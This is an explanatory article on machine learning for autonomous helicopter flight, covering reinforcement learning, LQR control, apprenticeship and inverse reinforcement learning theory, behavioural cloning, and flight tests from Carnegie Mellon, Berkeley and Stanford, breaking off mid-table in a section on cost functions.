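# Autonomous helicopter learning and what it showed about teaching machines by demonstration

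## How a helicopter is flown and how a controller is learned

Autonomous helicopter learning is the use of machine learning to produce the software that flies an unmanned helicopter. Between 2001 and 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University did this with radio-controlled helicopters, some as long as a small car and others sold to hobbyists. They used reinforcement learning, methods in which a computer searches for the behaviour that earns the highest score under a chosen formula. They also used demonstrations, which were recordings of flights by human pilots, with the helicopter's motion and the pilot's stick commands logged together. Methods that use an expert's demonstrations in this way are called apprenticeship learning, and the helicopters became one of its best-known examples.

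The computer learns a controller, a rule that turns an estimate of the helicopter's motion into commands many times a second. Papers on reinforcement learning call this rule a policy. Engineers can write one by hand for a simple task such as hovering, but the work is slow because a helicopter controller often has between 10 and 100 adjustable numbers, and changing one alters the effects of the others.

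### Why hovering is hard

A hovering helicopter is unstable, so a small tilt or drift grows if nobody corrects it. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, calls hovering the most challenging part of flying a helicopter, partly because the rotor creates gusts that buffet the aircraft. Adjusting any one control also requires adjusting the others, so the pilot must make corrections constantly.

One chain of these side effects appears at the start of the paper by Ng, Kim and colleagues, in *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the main rotor turns clockwise, seen from above. The torque that drives it round also twists the body of the helicopter the other way. A tail rotor cancels the twist by pushing the tail sideways, but that push makes the whole aircraft drift to the left. To stay over one spot, the helicopter has to lean slightly to the right, so that a small part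 of the main rotor's thrust opposes the drift. A perfectly level helicopter, in other words, does not stay put. (With a rotor that turns anticlockwise, the directions swap. Some manufacturers mount the rotor mast at a slight angle to build the lean in.)

Maneuvering a helicopter can cause unwanted motion. The main rotor works harder in a climb, which increases the torque and swings the nose unless the tail rotor compensates. A large turn made with the tail rotor pushes the aircraft sideways.

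The pilot also has only four controls, while it takes six numbers to describe where a helicopter is and which way it points. To move sideways the helicopter must first tilt, so any controller has to accept a brief error in orientation to correct an error in position.

### Twelve numbers and four controls

Ng and colleagues flew a Yamaha R-50, an unmanned helicopter about 3.6 metres long. It carried accelerometers, gyroscopes, satellite positioning and a compass. Fifty times a second, an onboard computer merged their readings into 12 numbers, called the *state*: three each for position, orientation (roll, pitch and yaw), velocity and rates of rotation.

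The 12 numbers are a convenient summary, but they leave a good deal out. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, the 2010 paper that brings together most of the Stanford work, Abbeel, Coates and Ng point out that the surrounding airflow, the rotor speed and the lag of the actuators also affect what the helicopter does next. Airflow is especially hard to account for because the helicopter itself produces it and it is hard to measure.

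Two of the four controls are the cyclic controls, which tilt the plane of the main rotor forwards or backwards and left or right. The helicopter accelerates in the direction of the tilt. The collective control changes the main rotor's thrust by changing the pitch angle of all its blades at once. The fourth control turns the nose by changing the thrust of the tail rotor. On the Stanford aircraft, this control set a desired rate of turn, and a small onboard circuit with its own gyroscope adjusted the tail blades to match.

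Aerobatic model helicopters can also take negative collective, which angles the blades the other way and directs the thrust towards the landing skids. In normal flight this pushes the helicopter down, but when it is upside down the same thrust holds it up, which is how a pilot hovers inverted. More positive collective now makes the helicopter sink, so a controller that works the right way up cannot be used unchanged after a half roll.

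### Hovering as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning requires a task to be described in a particular form, and hovering illustrates every part of that form. The state $s$ is the 12 numbers. The *action* $u$ is the setting of the four controls, which the controller chooses 50 times a second.

A *dynamics model* is a formula that predicts the next state from the present state and action. Ng and colleagues fitted theirs to 339 seconds of a human pilot's flying and held back another 140 seconds to check its predictions. A helicopter responds to its controls in the same way wherever it is and whichever compass direction it faces. They therefore described motion relative to the helicopter's own body and dropped position and compass heading, four of the state's 12 numbers, from what the model had to learn, so they needed less data. The model also includes random noise to represent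 gusts and everything else the model leaves out.

A *simulator* is a program that runs the model forward. Controllers can crash in it without damaging a real helicopter worth about 70,000 dollars.

The *reward function* scores each moment of flight. For hovering, Ng and colleagues used

$$r(s) = -\big[\alpha_x (x-x^*)^2 + \alpha_y (y-y^*)^2 + \alpha_z (z-z^*)^2 + \alpha_{\dot x}\dot x^2 + \alpha_{\dot y}\dot y^2 + \alpha_{\dot z}\dot z^2 + \alpha_{\omega}(\omega-\omega^*)^2\big]$$

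Here $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the position, the dotted letters are velocities, $\omega$ is the compass heading, and the stars mark the desired values. The best possible score is zero, which the helicopter earns by sitting motionless at the right spot and facing the right way. Because the errors are squared, being two metres off costs four times as much as being one metre off. A further penalty, on the size of the commands, favours smooth control. (Control engineers usually flip the sign and speak of a *cost function* to minimise.)

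The researchers chose the weights, the $\alpha$s, so that the terms would be roughly similar in size. The formula does not include roll or pitch, which leaves the helicopter free to lean, as it must to counter the drift from the tail rotor.

A controller $\pi$ then has an *expected total reward*,

$$U(\pi) = E\big[r(s_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2) + \dots\big]$$

where $E$ means the average over the random noise, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below one, makes later moments count a little less. The task is to find the controller with the highest $U$. Andrew Ng, who led the Stanford project, gave students the whole recipe in a few lines of Stanford University's *Machine Learning Lecture 19*: build a simulator, choose a reward such as the squared distance from a desired state, run a reinforcement learning algorithm in simulation, and take the controller that comes out.

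"Best" in this recipe means best for that model and that reward. If the model is wrong, a controller can fly well in the simulator and fail in the air. Better optimisation will not fix a wrong reward. If the reward puts too much weight on staying level, the wind carries the helicopter off, and if it puts too much on position, the helicopter may tip to a dangerous angle to get back to its spot.

### The linear quadratic regulator

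For one class of problems, mathematics supplies the best controller directly and the computer has no need to search. The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, applies when the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, and when the cost at each moment is quadratic:

$$\text{cost} = s^{\top} Q\, s + u^{\top} R\, u$$

Here the state $s$ measures how far the helicopter is from where it should be. $Q$ is a table of weights on those errors, and $R$ is a table of weights on the commands.

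The course notes *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* derive the solution by working backwards in time. At the final step a command can only add cost, so the best command is zero. One step earlier, the best command minimizes its own cost plus the cost of the state it leads to, and calculus shows that this command is proportional to the state. The same holds at every earlier step, so the controller reduces to $u = -Ks$, where $K$ is a table of *gains*, which set how much command to apply for each unit of error.

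A case with one dimension makes the role of the weights visible. Lund University's engineering faculty sets it as a problem in LTH's *Exercise 8. Linear-Quadratic Control*. In helicopter terms, let $x$ be the drift from the hover point and suppose that it changes at the rate $ax + u$. A positive $a$ means that the drift feeds on itself. Let the cost be $x^2 + \rho u^2$, added up over time, so that $\rho$ is the weight on control effort divided by the weight on drift. The best gain is

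$$K = a + \sqrt{a^2 + 1/\rho}$$

Take $a = 1$ per second, so that uncorrected drift grows about 2.7 times every second.

| Effort weight ÷ drift weight ($\rho$) | Gain $K$ | Time for the drift to shrink to 37% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 0.10 s |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.71 s |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 s |

Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so multiplying both by ten leaves the controller unchanged. When the weight on effort is relatively small, the controller reacts to a small drift with a violent command. That looks fine in the model, but a real helicopter has delays and quirks that the model lacks. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* recounts that engineers in the 1970s criticised LQR for such stiff, jittery commands. A common remedy, which the Stanford group adopted, is to also penalise sudden changes of command.

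As the designer penalises control more heavily, the gain for an unstable aircraft levels off at $2a$ instead of falling to zero. Any gain below $a$ would let the drift grow, and endlessly growing drift would be penalised more than any amount of control effort. For a stable aircraft, with $a$ negative, the gain given by the same formula shrinks to zero, because the drift dies away without control.

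A real helicopter's dynamics are far from linear, so the standard approach is to pick a *target trajectory*, the sequence of positions, orientations and speeds that the helicopter should follow, and measure errors from it. The computer approximates the dynamics as linear near that trajectory, solves the LQR problem and simulates the resulting flight. It then repeats these steps around the simulated path until the solution barely changes. Abbeel and colleagues computed their aerobatic controllers this way.

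LQR gives no method for choosing $Q$ and $R$. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Benjamin Recht observes that engineers are usually given the dynamics but have complete discretion over the cost, and that designing it "tends to be an art form". A current textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still treats choosing the two tables as a central question of LQR design.

### What a pilot's flight can supply

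Skilled pilots make these trade-offs in practice, even if they could not write them down as numbers. But a machine can learn from a pilot in several ways, which leave different amounts of the work to the engineers.

The most modest use of a demonstration is as data for the dynamics model. The pilot need not fly elegantly or perform the manoeuvre to be learned. Abbeel and colleagues asked for about 20 minutes of flight with abrupt movements of each stick, since these reveal how the helicopter responds. The recording shows only what the aircraft is capable of, so people still have to specify what they want it to do.

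A demonstration can also supply the weights of a reward function. If the pilot holds position more tightly than the controller does and lets the angle vary more, that is a reason to raise the weight on position. Inverse reinforcement learning automates this kind of inference. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used a pilot's flights to help find both a dynamics model and a reward function. Someone still has to decide which quantities the reward function includes.

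For aerobatics, specifying the target trajectory is often the harder problem. To specify a flip by hand, an engineer would have to write down the helicopter's position, angle and speed at every instant, and the result would have to be both recognisable as a flip and physically possible to fly. It is much easier to record an expert pilot flying one. The recorded path is flyable because a helicopter has already flown it, though it will include the pilot's wobbles and drift. The reward function then penalises departures from that path.

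Finally, in behavioural cloning, the engineers train the controller to copy the pilot's command in each state, with no reward function and no model. Unlike a replay of recorded stick movements, which fails because no two flights unfold in quite the same way, a cloned controller reacts to the current state. But it is unreliable in unfamiliar states. A small error takes the helicopter into a state the pilot seldom visited, where there are few commands to copy, and on an unstable aircraft small errors grow. For the Stanford aerobatic controllers, engineers used the pilots' flights to produce models, reward weights and target trajectories, and an optimisation method then computed the commands rather than copying the pilots'.

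### Timeline, 2001 to 2010

The sequence starts at Carnegie Mellon with Bagnell and Schneider's *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods* (2001). Ng began at Berkeley and then moved to Stanford, where Pieter Abbeel and Adam Coates joined the project. Stanford's project page lists three pilots: Mark Diel for most of 2003, Benedict Tse until November 2006, and Garett Oku after that.

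| Date | Group | Aircraft | Subject of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Carnegie Mellon | Yamaha R-50 | Hovering |
| 2003 | Berkeley and Stanford | Yamaha R-50 | Hovering and competition manoeuvres |
| 2003–2004 | Stanford | Bergen Industrial Twin | Inverted hovering |
| 2006–2007 | Stanford | XCell Tempest | Flips, rolls and funnels (fast sideways circles) |
| 2007–2008 | Stanford | Aerobatic models, among them the XCell Tempest | Manoeuvres and air shows from several demonstrations; autorotation (landing without engine power) |
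| 2010 | Berkeley and Stanford | The Stanford helicopters | Journal paper uniting the earlier work |

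## Theorems about matching an expert

Between the inverted hovering of 2003–2004 and the aerobatics of 2006–2007, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published two theorems about learning from a demonstrator. The 2004 theorem covers tasks whose reward function nobody can write down, and the 2005 theorem covers machines whose dynamics nobody knows well. Both guarantee a controller that performs nearly as well as the expert, under assumptions that a real helicopter meets only roughly.

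### Many reward functions fit one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is difficult because too many reward functions can explain the same flying. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given controller is optimal. These always include the function that scores every moment zero, since all controllers tie on it. Lecture slides by Mario Martin add that any constant reward explains any behaviour. Multiplying a reward function by five doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and neither does "shaping", which adds bonuses that cancel out over time.

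To break ties between reward functions, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They presented this as a heuristic, and it doesn't guarantee that the chosen function reflects what the pilot cares about.

Recent theory describes the ambiguity more exactly, usually by assuming an expert who favours better actions but acts with some randomness. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, under this assumption, demonstrations in a single system are consistent with a whole subspace of reward functions, but that demonstrations in two sufficiently different systems can determine which is correct. For helicopters, the same pilot would have to pursue the same aims on two aircraft that respond differently. This is worthwhile if the reward function will be reused on a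 third aircraft, but a learner can match the pilot on the original helicopter without knowing the true reward function.

### Matching features instead of finding the reward

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its example. A driver trades off following distance, lane, speed and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they did not believe they could write down the weight of each factor. Engineers in that position usually adjusted a reward function by hand until the behaviour looked right.

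Abbeel and Ng assumed that engineers can at least list the quantities that matter, which they called *features*. Write $\phi(s)$ for the list of $k$ features of a state, each between 0 and 1. The expert's reward function is then

$$R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$$

where the weights $w^*$ are unknown and their absolute values add up to at most 1. The dynamics are known, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can compute the best controller for any reward function it receives. The expert does not have to be optimal.

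The central definition is that of a controller's *feature expectations*:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\big[\phi(s_0) + \gamma\,\phi(s_1) + \gamma^2 \phi(s_2) + \dots\big]$$

This is a list of $k$ expected totals, one for each feature. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a controller's expected total reward is simply $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two controllers with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. If the feature expectations differ by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the rewards are also close:

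$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^*\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_E$ belongs to the expert, and the last step holds because the length of $w^*$ is at most 1. So it is enough to match $\mu_E$, which anyone can estimate by averaging over the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng did this with a loop:

1. Start with any controller and compute its feature expectations.
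2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every controller found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is $\varepsilon$ or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best controller for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

The loop ends with a collection of controllers. Whatever the true weights are, at least one controller scores within $\varepsilon$ of the expert, but which one depends on the weights. An engineer can examine the controllers (at most $k+1$ of them) and pick one. Alternatively, the computer can pick one at random before each flight, with probabilities chosen so that the average features match the expert's.

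A hovering task might have two features, one that equals 1 whenever the helicopter is within a metre of its spot and another that equals 1 whenever the stick movements are gentle. Multiplying the feature expectations by $1-\gamma$ turns them into shares of time. The pilot is on station 80% of the time and gentle half of the time, which corresponds to the point (0.8, 0.5). In this example, the loop starts with a poor controller at (0.2, 0.5), and every other possible controller lies within the triangle formed by the poor one, a tight one at (0.9, 0.3) and a gentle one at (0.6, 0.9).

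The pilot beats the poor controller only on position, so the first round puts all the weight on position, and the tight controller is best for that reward. In the second round, the pilot most clearly beats both the poor and tight controllers when position and gentleness are weighted 2 to 7, and the gentle controller is best for those weights. The loop then stops, because flying the tight controller two times out of three and the gentle one otherwise exactly matches the pilot's (0.8, 0.5).

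Suppose the pilot in fact values position twice as much as gentleness. The loop tried 1 to 0 and 2 to 7 and never arrived at 2 to 1. Yet with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 the pilot and the mixture both earn 0.7, and they would tie under any other weights too. The match is only on average, however. No single flight of the mixture resembles the pilot's, since two out of three are twitchy and the third wanders. The intermediate controllers can also be extreme, like the tight one here, which is harmless in a simulator. (On the real helicopter in 2006 the Stanford team found such weights often unsafe to fly and adjusted them by hand.)

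The loop always terminates, and the reason is geometric. Draw a line from the best mixture so far to the expert's point. The weights point along that line, and the new controller is the best there is for those weights, so it lies at least as far in that direction as the expert does. Some blend of the old mixture and the new controller must therefore be closer to the expert. Abbeel and Ng worked out the least by which the gap shrinks in a round and got a limit on the number of rounds of order

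$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$$

If the feature list is incomplete, a weighted sum of the features can only approximate the true reward, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in that approximation. People therefore still specify the goal by choosing the features. A controller that matches the pilot on position and gentleness may differ from the pilot in anything the engineers left off the list.

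To test the method, one of the researchers drove a simulated car in five styles, from "nice" to "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible), for two minutes each. Fifteen features described the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car. After 30 rounds, the researchers picked a controller for each style by inspection, and all five recognisably reproduced the style. The numbers matched less closely. The nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned controller spent 32%. The weights computed for that style rewarded collisions, as they should, although the theory does not guarantee correct weights.

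*Principles of Robot Autonomy* still teaches feature matching as the way to deal with ambiguous rewards, in a slightly stricter form that requires the match to hold from every starting state.

### How many demonstrations the proof requires

Since $\mu_E$ is an average over demonstrations, the proof also has to specify how many are enough. For the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$, Abbeel and Ng showed that it suffices to have

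$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

The Stanford group's reward function for aerobatics in 2006 had 24 features. With $k = 24$, a 5% chance of failure, and an allowed shortfall of 10% of the largest possible total reward, so that $\varepsilon(1-\gamma) = 0.1$, the formula gives about 33,000 demonstrations. At five minutes a flight, that is some 2,700 hours in the air. Reducing the allowed shortfall to 1% would take 3.3 million flights. The proof's formula for the number of rounds gives a similarly large figure, nearly 19,000 for the same 24 features and 10% tolerance, even when the expert's features are known exactly.

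These numbers are sufficient but much larger than necessary, since two minutes of driving was enough in practice. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst case, where each feature varies over its full range from one demonstration to the next. A skilled pilot's flights vary much less. The proof also requires the averages of all 24 features to be accurate at the same time, and accurate enough for even the least favourable weights.

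Part of the data requirement is unavoidable, though. The bound grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the permitted shortfall takes four times as many demonstrations. In *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) studied learners that see the expert's features but not the expert's actions, and proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. They counted single moments of expert behaviour, whereas Abbeel and Ng counted whole demonstrations. In their example, the expert is in a good state slightly more than half the time and in a bad state otherwise. Detecting so small a bias takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations, as it does for a slightly unfair coin. They also showed that if the system's dynamics are unknown, a learner that doesn't see the actions needs trials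 on the system itself, however much expert data it has.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a faster rate for a different measure, the divergence between the whole distribution of the learned controller's trajectories and the expert's. It assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the expert acts with some randomness. After $n$ demonstrations the excess divergence shrinks like $1/n$, where earlier analyses of this kind of method gave $1/\sqrt{n}$. The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate if different weights produce different behaviour, a condition that sets aside the ambiguity Ng and Russell described. The gap in reward can be as large as the square root of the divergence, so halving it may still take four times as many flights.

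### Doing better than the expert

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) pointed out that the 2004 guarantee for feature matching is two-sided, because the apprentice does almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly". If the demonstrator flies poorly, the learned controller will too.

Syed and Schapire's alternative also requires knowing the sign of each feature, meaning whether it is good or bad. Engineers often know that being on station is good and that jerking the sticks is bad, even if they cannot say how much each matters. The method is a game in which one player picks a controller and the other picks nonnegative weights that make that controller look as bad as possible next to the expert. The best controller against this opponent is at least as good as the expert under every allowed set of weights, and sometimes strictly better.

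In the hovering task, a sloppier pilot might be at (0.6, 0.5). The 2004 loop would reproduce that point exactly by flying the poor starting controller one time in three. The solution to the game is a mixture of the tight and gentle controllers at about (0.73, 0.63), which beats the pilot on both measures.

Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms on a small driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. A "fast" expert ignored collisions, and a "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

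| Demonstrator | Measure | Expert | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Speed | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Fast | Collisions per second | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Speed | Slow | Slow | Medium |
| Bad | Collisions per second | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0 |
| Bad | Off-road events per second | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

With no expert, the Syed and Schapire algorithm also drove at medium speed without collisions or leaving the road. By these measures, the bad expert's demonstration contributed nothing, and the good driving came entirely from the signs the engineers gave the features. If the engineers are unsure of a sign, they can enter the feature twice, once as positive and once as negative, but if they do this for every feature, the algorithm loses its advantage and goes back to mimicking the expert.

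The number of rounds grows with $\log k$ instead of $k \log k$. The bound on demonstrations also drops a factor of $k$. For 24 features and the same tolerances, it falls from about 33,000 to about 12,400 if the other sources of error are negligible. Syed and Schapire believed, after corresponding with Abbeel, that the same reduction applies to the 2004 algorithm.

### Learning the dynamics without exploring

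The 2004 theorem assumes the dynamics are known. A helicopter's dynamics have to be estimated from flight data, which raises the question of where to fly to collect that data.

The leading theoretical answer at the time was E3, an algorithm that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It keeps track of which combinations of state and action it has tried often enough to predict their results. While important ones remain unfamiliar, it runs an *exploration policy*, a controller designed to reach them. Once its model of the system is good enough, it switches to an *exploitation policy*, the controller that earns the most reward according to the model. The algorithm provably reaches near-optimal performance in a reasonable number of steps.

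On a helicopter, the unfamiliar states include steep dives near the ground and violent reversals of the controls. E3 would steer the helicopter into these states because nobody has data on them, and the helicopter would crash. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, compared this to exploring a chemical plant until it explodes. The first crash in their helicopter work happened when a human pilot, exploring the limits of the aircraft, moved the sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

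Abbeel and Ng's own algorithm has no exploration step. A pilot demonstrates the task, and the computer fits a dynamics model to the recorded flights. It then finds the best controller for that model, and the team test-flies it. The process stops if the controller scores about as well as the pilot. Otherwise, the computer adds the data from the failed flights, refits the model and computes a new controller. Abbeel and Ng noted that control engineers already did something similar when they corrected a simulator after a disappointing test.

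The reward function is given this time. The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and systems whose next state is a linear function of the commands and of some chosen features of the present state, plus random noise. In either case, if the true dynamics are among the models that the computer can fit, then with high probability the loop ends with a controller at most $\alpha$ worse than the pilot, after a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the problem.

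The proof depends on the *simulation lemma*. Suppose that a model's predictions are off by at most $\varepsilon$ in a certain set of states and actions, and that a controller strays outside that set with probability at most $\eta$. Over $H$ steps, with a reward of at most $R_{\max}$ per step, the model's estimate of the controller's total reward is off by at most

$$H^2 \varepsilon R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max}$$

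A model therefore has to be accurate only in the states the controller visits. The computer chooses a new controller only if the model predicts that it will earn at least as much reward as the pilot's way of flying. After enough demonstrations, the model predicts the pilot's reward accurately, so if a test flight falls clearly short of the pilot, the model must have been wrong about the new controller. By the lemma, that controller must have visited states that the model predicts badly, and the flight recorded data there. The model can mispredict a state only so many times before learning it, so test flights must eventually stop falling clearly short of the pilot.

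Data from failed flights might, in principle, spoil what the model had learned about the pilot's flying. For the linear systems, Abbeel and Ng let an adversary choose all the later data and showed that even this rarely spoils the model. After enough demonstrations, the true parameters fit the data better than any badly wrong ones, and the chance that later data ever reverses this is exponentially small.

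The machine learning researcher John Langford discussed the paper that year in a blog post, *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*. He explained the value of a demonstration with a task that requires one particular sequence of actions. A learner can memorise the sequence after seeing it once, while finding it by accident takes time exponential in its length. With four possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion sequences. Langford also questioned computing an approximate controller from an approximate model, since a general principle of learning is to avoid approximating twice. He asked whether one could merge the two steps, so that the model is fitted with the controller in mind.

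### What "polynomial" promises

A polynomial bound limits how fast the required effort grows as the problem gets bigger. It rules out the exponential growth in Langford's example, but the numbers can still be enormous. For systems with finitely many states, the 2005 proof requires

$$N_T \ge \frac{4096\,|S|^3 |A|\, H^5 R_{\max}^3}{\alpha^3}\,\log\frac{256\, H^2 R_{\max} |S|^3|A|}{\delta\alpha}$$

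demonstrations, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Take a toy problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, a tolerance of 10% of the maximum reward and a 5% chance of failure. The answer is about 35 trillion. The proof also calls for about 450,000 trials of each new controller, to measure its score reliably.

Later analyses require far less data. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists a 2023 result for an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. For the toy problem, its formulas give roughly 300 demonstrations and 400,000 interactions with the system, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The result does not require the reward function.

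The finite version is impractical for a helicopter, because dividing each of the 12 state variables into even ten levels gives a trillion states. The linear version matters more because its bound is polynomial in the number of variables.

Neither version limits how badly a test flight can go. The proof treats a crash as a low score, after which the next trial starts with an intact aircraft. It even relies on failures, because each one takes the helicopter into states where the model is wrong. Abbeel and Ng's view that the loop is safer than E3 was a practical judgement, supported by experience. They had flown many dozens of exploitation policies, and none had deliberately jerked the helicopter about as their pilot had.

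### When no available model is right

The 12-number state omits the airflow around the helicopter, and no linear formula captures that airflow, so the assumption that the true dynamics are among the candidate models is false. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) asked which guarantees still hold without that assumption.

The analysis begins with the simplest procedure, which is to collect data once, fit a model and optimise a controller using that model. The model can be accurate on its training data and still produce a terrible controller. In states with little training data, the model may wrongly predict good performance, and the optimiser will then choose a controller that visits those states. The bound multiplies the model's error by a factor measuring how much more often the new controller visits a state than that state appears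 in the training data. This factor can be arbitrarily large.

Test-flying and refitting, as in the 2005 loop, deals with this mismatch but introduces another weakness. The pilot demonstrates only at the start, so the demonstrations become a shrinking share of the data. This would do no harm if one of the candidate models matched the true dynamics, because that model could fit all the flights. When every model is wrong somewhere, the best overall fit may trade accuracy on the pilot's flying for accuracy on the mediocre flights that now make up most of the data.

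Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to draw half of each new batch from the current controller and half from a fixed source of useful states, such as the expert's flights or points near the target trajectory. They called this source an exploration distribution, but it is the opposite of exploration in the E3 sense, since it works best when it covers the states that good controllers visit. They guarantee that if the optimiser works well, either the loop finds a good controller or no model in the class fits the combined data well, in which case the engineers need a better class of models.

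Ross and Bagnell tested this on the simulated helicopter from Abbeel and Ng's 2005 work, with 21 state variables and random forces on the aircraft. The tasks were hovering and a nose-in funnel, in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis with its nose pointing at the centre. They tested hovering with and without a delay of one time step in the controls, which a model based only on the current state cannot represent. Over 20 repetitions, the 2005 method improved on its first controller and then stopped improving, which Ross and Bagnell attributed to the lack of further demonstrations. Their own method reached good performance with every source of data they tried. In hovering it eventually outperformed the expert, a controller computed by linearising the true dynamics around the hover point. During training they cut off any hover run that strayed too far, which is easy to do in a simulator.

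### Copying the pilot's commands

Behavioural cloning is unreliable in unfamiliar states, and because one small mistake there leads to a larger one, theorists call the problem *compounding error*.

Suppose a controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake at each step of a 500-step flight. If it recovers at once from every mistake, it spends an average of half a step per flight in trouble. If it never recovers from its first mistake, the average is about 107 steps. When mistakes are rare, the damage in the second case grows roughly with the square of the flight's length. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives a short history of attempts to do better. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert then supplies the right action for the states the learner reached. Later work showed that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst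 case. A 2024 paper by Dylan Foster and colleagues showed that cloning with a suitable training objective can keep the damage from depending on length at all when the total penalty is limited and the same parameters govern every step.

Those encouraging results suit discrete choices, such as the next word in a sentence. A helicopter's commands vary continuously, and the theoretical results for that case are much worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the errors of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system is stable and disturbances die out by themselves. For systems that may be unstable, they proved that no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, whatever form its controller takes.

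At the drift rate used earlier, a hovering helicopter's uncorrected error of one millimetre grows to 22 metres in ten seconds.

Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain cloning works, even on an unstable system, if the expert keeps it stable and the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states around the usual path. Flights that all follow the same line don't meet this condition, even if they are flawless. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends deliberately collecting varied demonstrations and using action chunking, in which the controller commits to a short sequence of commands at a time. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that when the expert's actions are noisy, learning from recordings alone can again get exponentially worse as the task gets longer, and that asking the expert for feedback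 on the learner's own attempts can avoid this.

The impossibility proof of Simchowitz and colleagues depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. It uses two systems that look alike in the demonstrations but need different corrections, so a controller that imitates the expert well on both will destabilise one. A learner with an accurate dynamics model could tell them apart. The Stanford group fitted such a model before computing any commands, and could use test flights to find where the model was wrong.

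## Flight tests with hand-written goals, 2001 to 2004

Three learned controllers flew real helicopters before Abbeel and Ng published either of their theorems. In all three projects, engineers used a pilot's recorded flights to build the dynamics model, which predicted how the aircraft would respond to its controls. They wrote the reward function, which defined good flying, by hand. They soon found that the obvious formula for a task, such as the squared distance from the hover point, could reward the wrong behaviour.

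### One controller for many possible helicopters

At Carnegie Mellon in 2001, Bagnell and Schneider put a learned controller with ten adjustable numbers on a Yamaha R-50. It operated the two cyclic controls, which tilt the helicopter to move it horizontally, while conventional controllers controlled height and heading.

Many slightly different dynamics models fit a few minutes of flight data about equally well. Bagnell and Schneider kept a distribution of plausible models and looked for the values of the controller's ten parameters that performed best on average across them. The usual practice was to optimise the controller for the single best-fitting model.

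The one-dimensional hover from the discussion of LQR shows why it helps to search over many models. Drift grows at a rate $a$, and the controller pushes back with gain $K$. If the best-fitting model has $a = 1$ per second and the designer penalises effort heavily, LQR gives a gain of about 2.0. Suppose the real helicopter has $a = 2.2$. The gain is then too small, and the drift grows until the helicopter leaves the field. A search that uses only the best-fitting model never tests this case, but a search over models with $a$ anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 often tests cases like it, where low gains perform very badly, and so settles on a larger gain.

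### How much worse is 25 metres than one?

Bagnell and Schneider compared two ways of scoring a position error of $x$ metres. One was the standard quadratic cost, $x^2$. The other was a *saturating* cost, which levels off as the error grows:

$$\frac{10x^2}{x^2+1}$$

| Position error | Quadratic cost | Saturating cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 1 m | 1 | 5.0 |
| 3 m | 9 | 9.0 |
| 10 m | 100 | 9.9 |
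| 25 m | 625 | 9.98 |

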